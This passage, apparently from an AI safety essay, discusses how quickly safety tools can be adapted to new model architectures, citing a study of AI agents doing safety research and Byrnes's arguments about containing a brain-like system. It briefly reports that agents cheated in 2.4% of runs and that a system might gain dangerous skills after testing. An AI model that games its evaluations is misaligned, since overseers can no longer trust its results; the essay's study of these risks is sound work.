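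The researchers also collected ideas from 28 people with experience in AI safety, covering seven of the problems. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. The comparison wasn't fair, because the people had up to eight hours each but couldn't test and revise their ideas, and the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts. The agents' low cost is still striking. At about $4 an hour each, they cost at most 5 × 48 × $4 = $960 per problem, plus the GPUs.

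In three of the ten problems, the model being trained was Qwen3.5-2B, one of Alibaba's hybrid models. The results suggest that agents can already redo this kind of safety training on a changed sequence layer within days, though the study wasn't about architecture.

But the agents need a good test to aim at. If a new design failed in a way nobody had seen before, people would first have to notice the failure and work out how to measure it. The agents also needed watching. The researchers found cheating in 2.4% of 1,601 runs and excluded those runs.

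### Preparing for a design nobody has seen

In *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes argues that people need to work out alignment methods and testing procedures before the new approach looks relevant, because he expects little time between its first impressive results and superintelligence. He doesn't expect the new systems to help, because by the time they could do useful alignment research, finishing a superintelligence would be much easier than making it safe. He welcomes help from language models but thinks they will remain ordinary productivity tools. Chen and colleagues' results are some evidence against that, at least for problems that people can already measure.

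He also expects developers to keep improving such a system instead of releasing it. Rules that apply only at release might then come too late, though a test before internal use, like OpenAI's, could still apply. And since the system would keep learning, it might lack a dangerous skill when tested and learn it later.

One objection is that nobody can build tools for an unknown design. Wang and Reid couldn't have written a lens for Mamba's recurrent state before Mamba existed. Byrnes answers that if the new approach resembles the brain, researchers can study brains now. But he says that nobody knows how the cortex works and that there are dozens of conflicting theories about it, so this preparation can only be fairly general. It could cover what goals such a system might have and how to contain it during tests, but probably not how to read its internal values.

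### When a delay helps

A slow rebuild gives safety researchers useful time only if they have something to study while they wait. In the earlier example, the project takes 9 months: 3 for kernels, 4 for training settings and 2 for post-training. Suppose safety tools take 6 months to adapt, and the work can't start until there is a trained model to study. All these durations are invented.

| Case | First model to study | Design finished | Safety tools ready | Time without safety tools |
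|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original plan | Month 7 | Month 9 | Month 13 | 4 months |
| Kernels take 12 months | Month 16 | Month 18 | Month 22 | 4 months |
| Post-training takes 8 months | Month 7 | Month 15 | Month 13 | None |
| Small working model once the kernels are ready | Month 3 | Month 9 | Month 9 | None |
| Preparation cuts the safety work to 2 months | Month 7 | Month 9 | Month 9 | None |

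If kernels take a long time to rebuild, safety and capability work are delayed equally, and the gap between them stays the same. A delay in rebuilding post-training helps safety work catch up, because safety researchers already have a model to study by then. Giving them a small early version of the model helps just as much without delaying anything.

Changed sequence layers have been close to the fourth case. Anyone could study small Mamba models from the end of 2023, long before Kimi K3. Looped models were further from it, since outsiders had only small ones to study when Astra came out. If a company keeps a design secret until release, its own staff may have time to adapt the tools, but outside researchers can't start until it ships.

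For the system that Byrnes expects, the answer depends on whether weaker versions come first, which he and Greenblatt disagree about. If they do, as Greenblatt thinks, researchers can adapt safety tools to those versions while engineers improve the design. If the system does nothing notable until it is almost finished, researchers will have little to study beforehand, and a longer rebuild will mostly postpone the problem. The extra time could still help with the general preparation that Byrnes wants, but only if people start before they can see the need for it.
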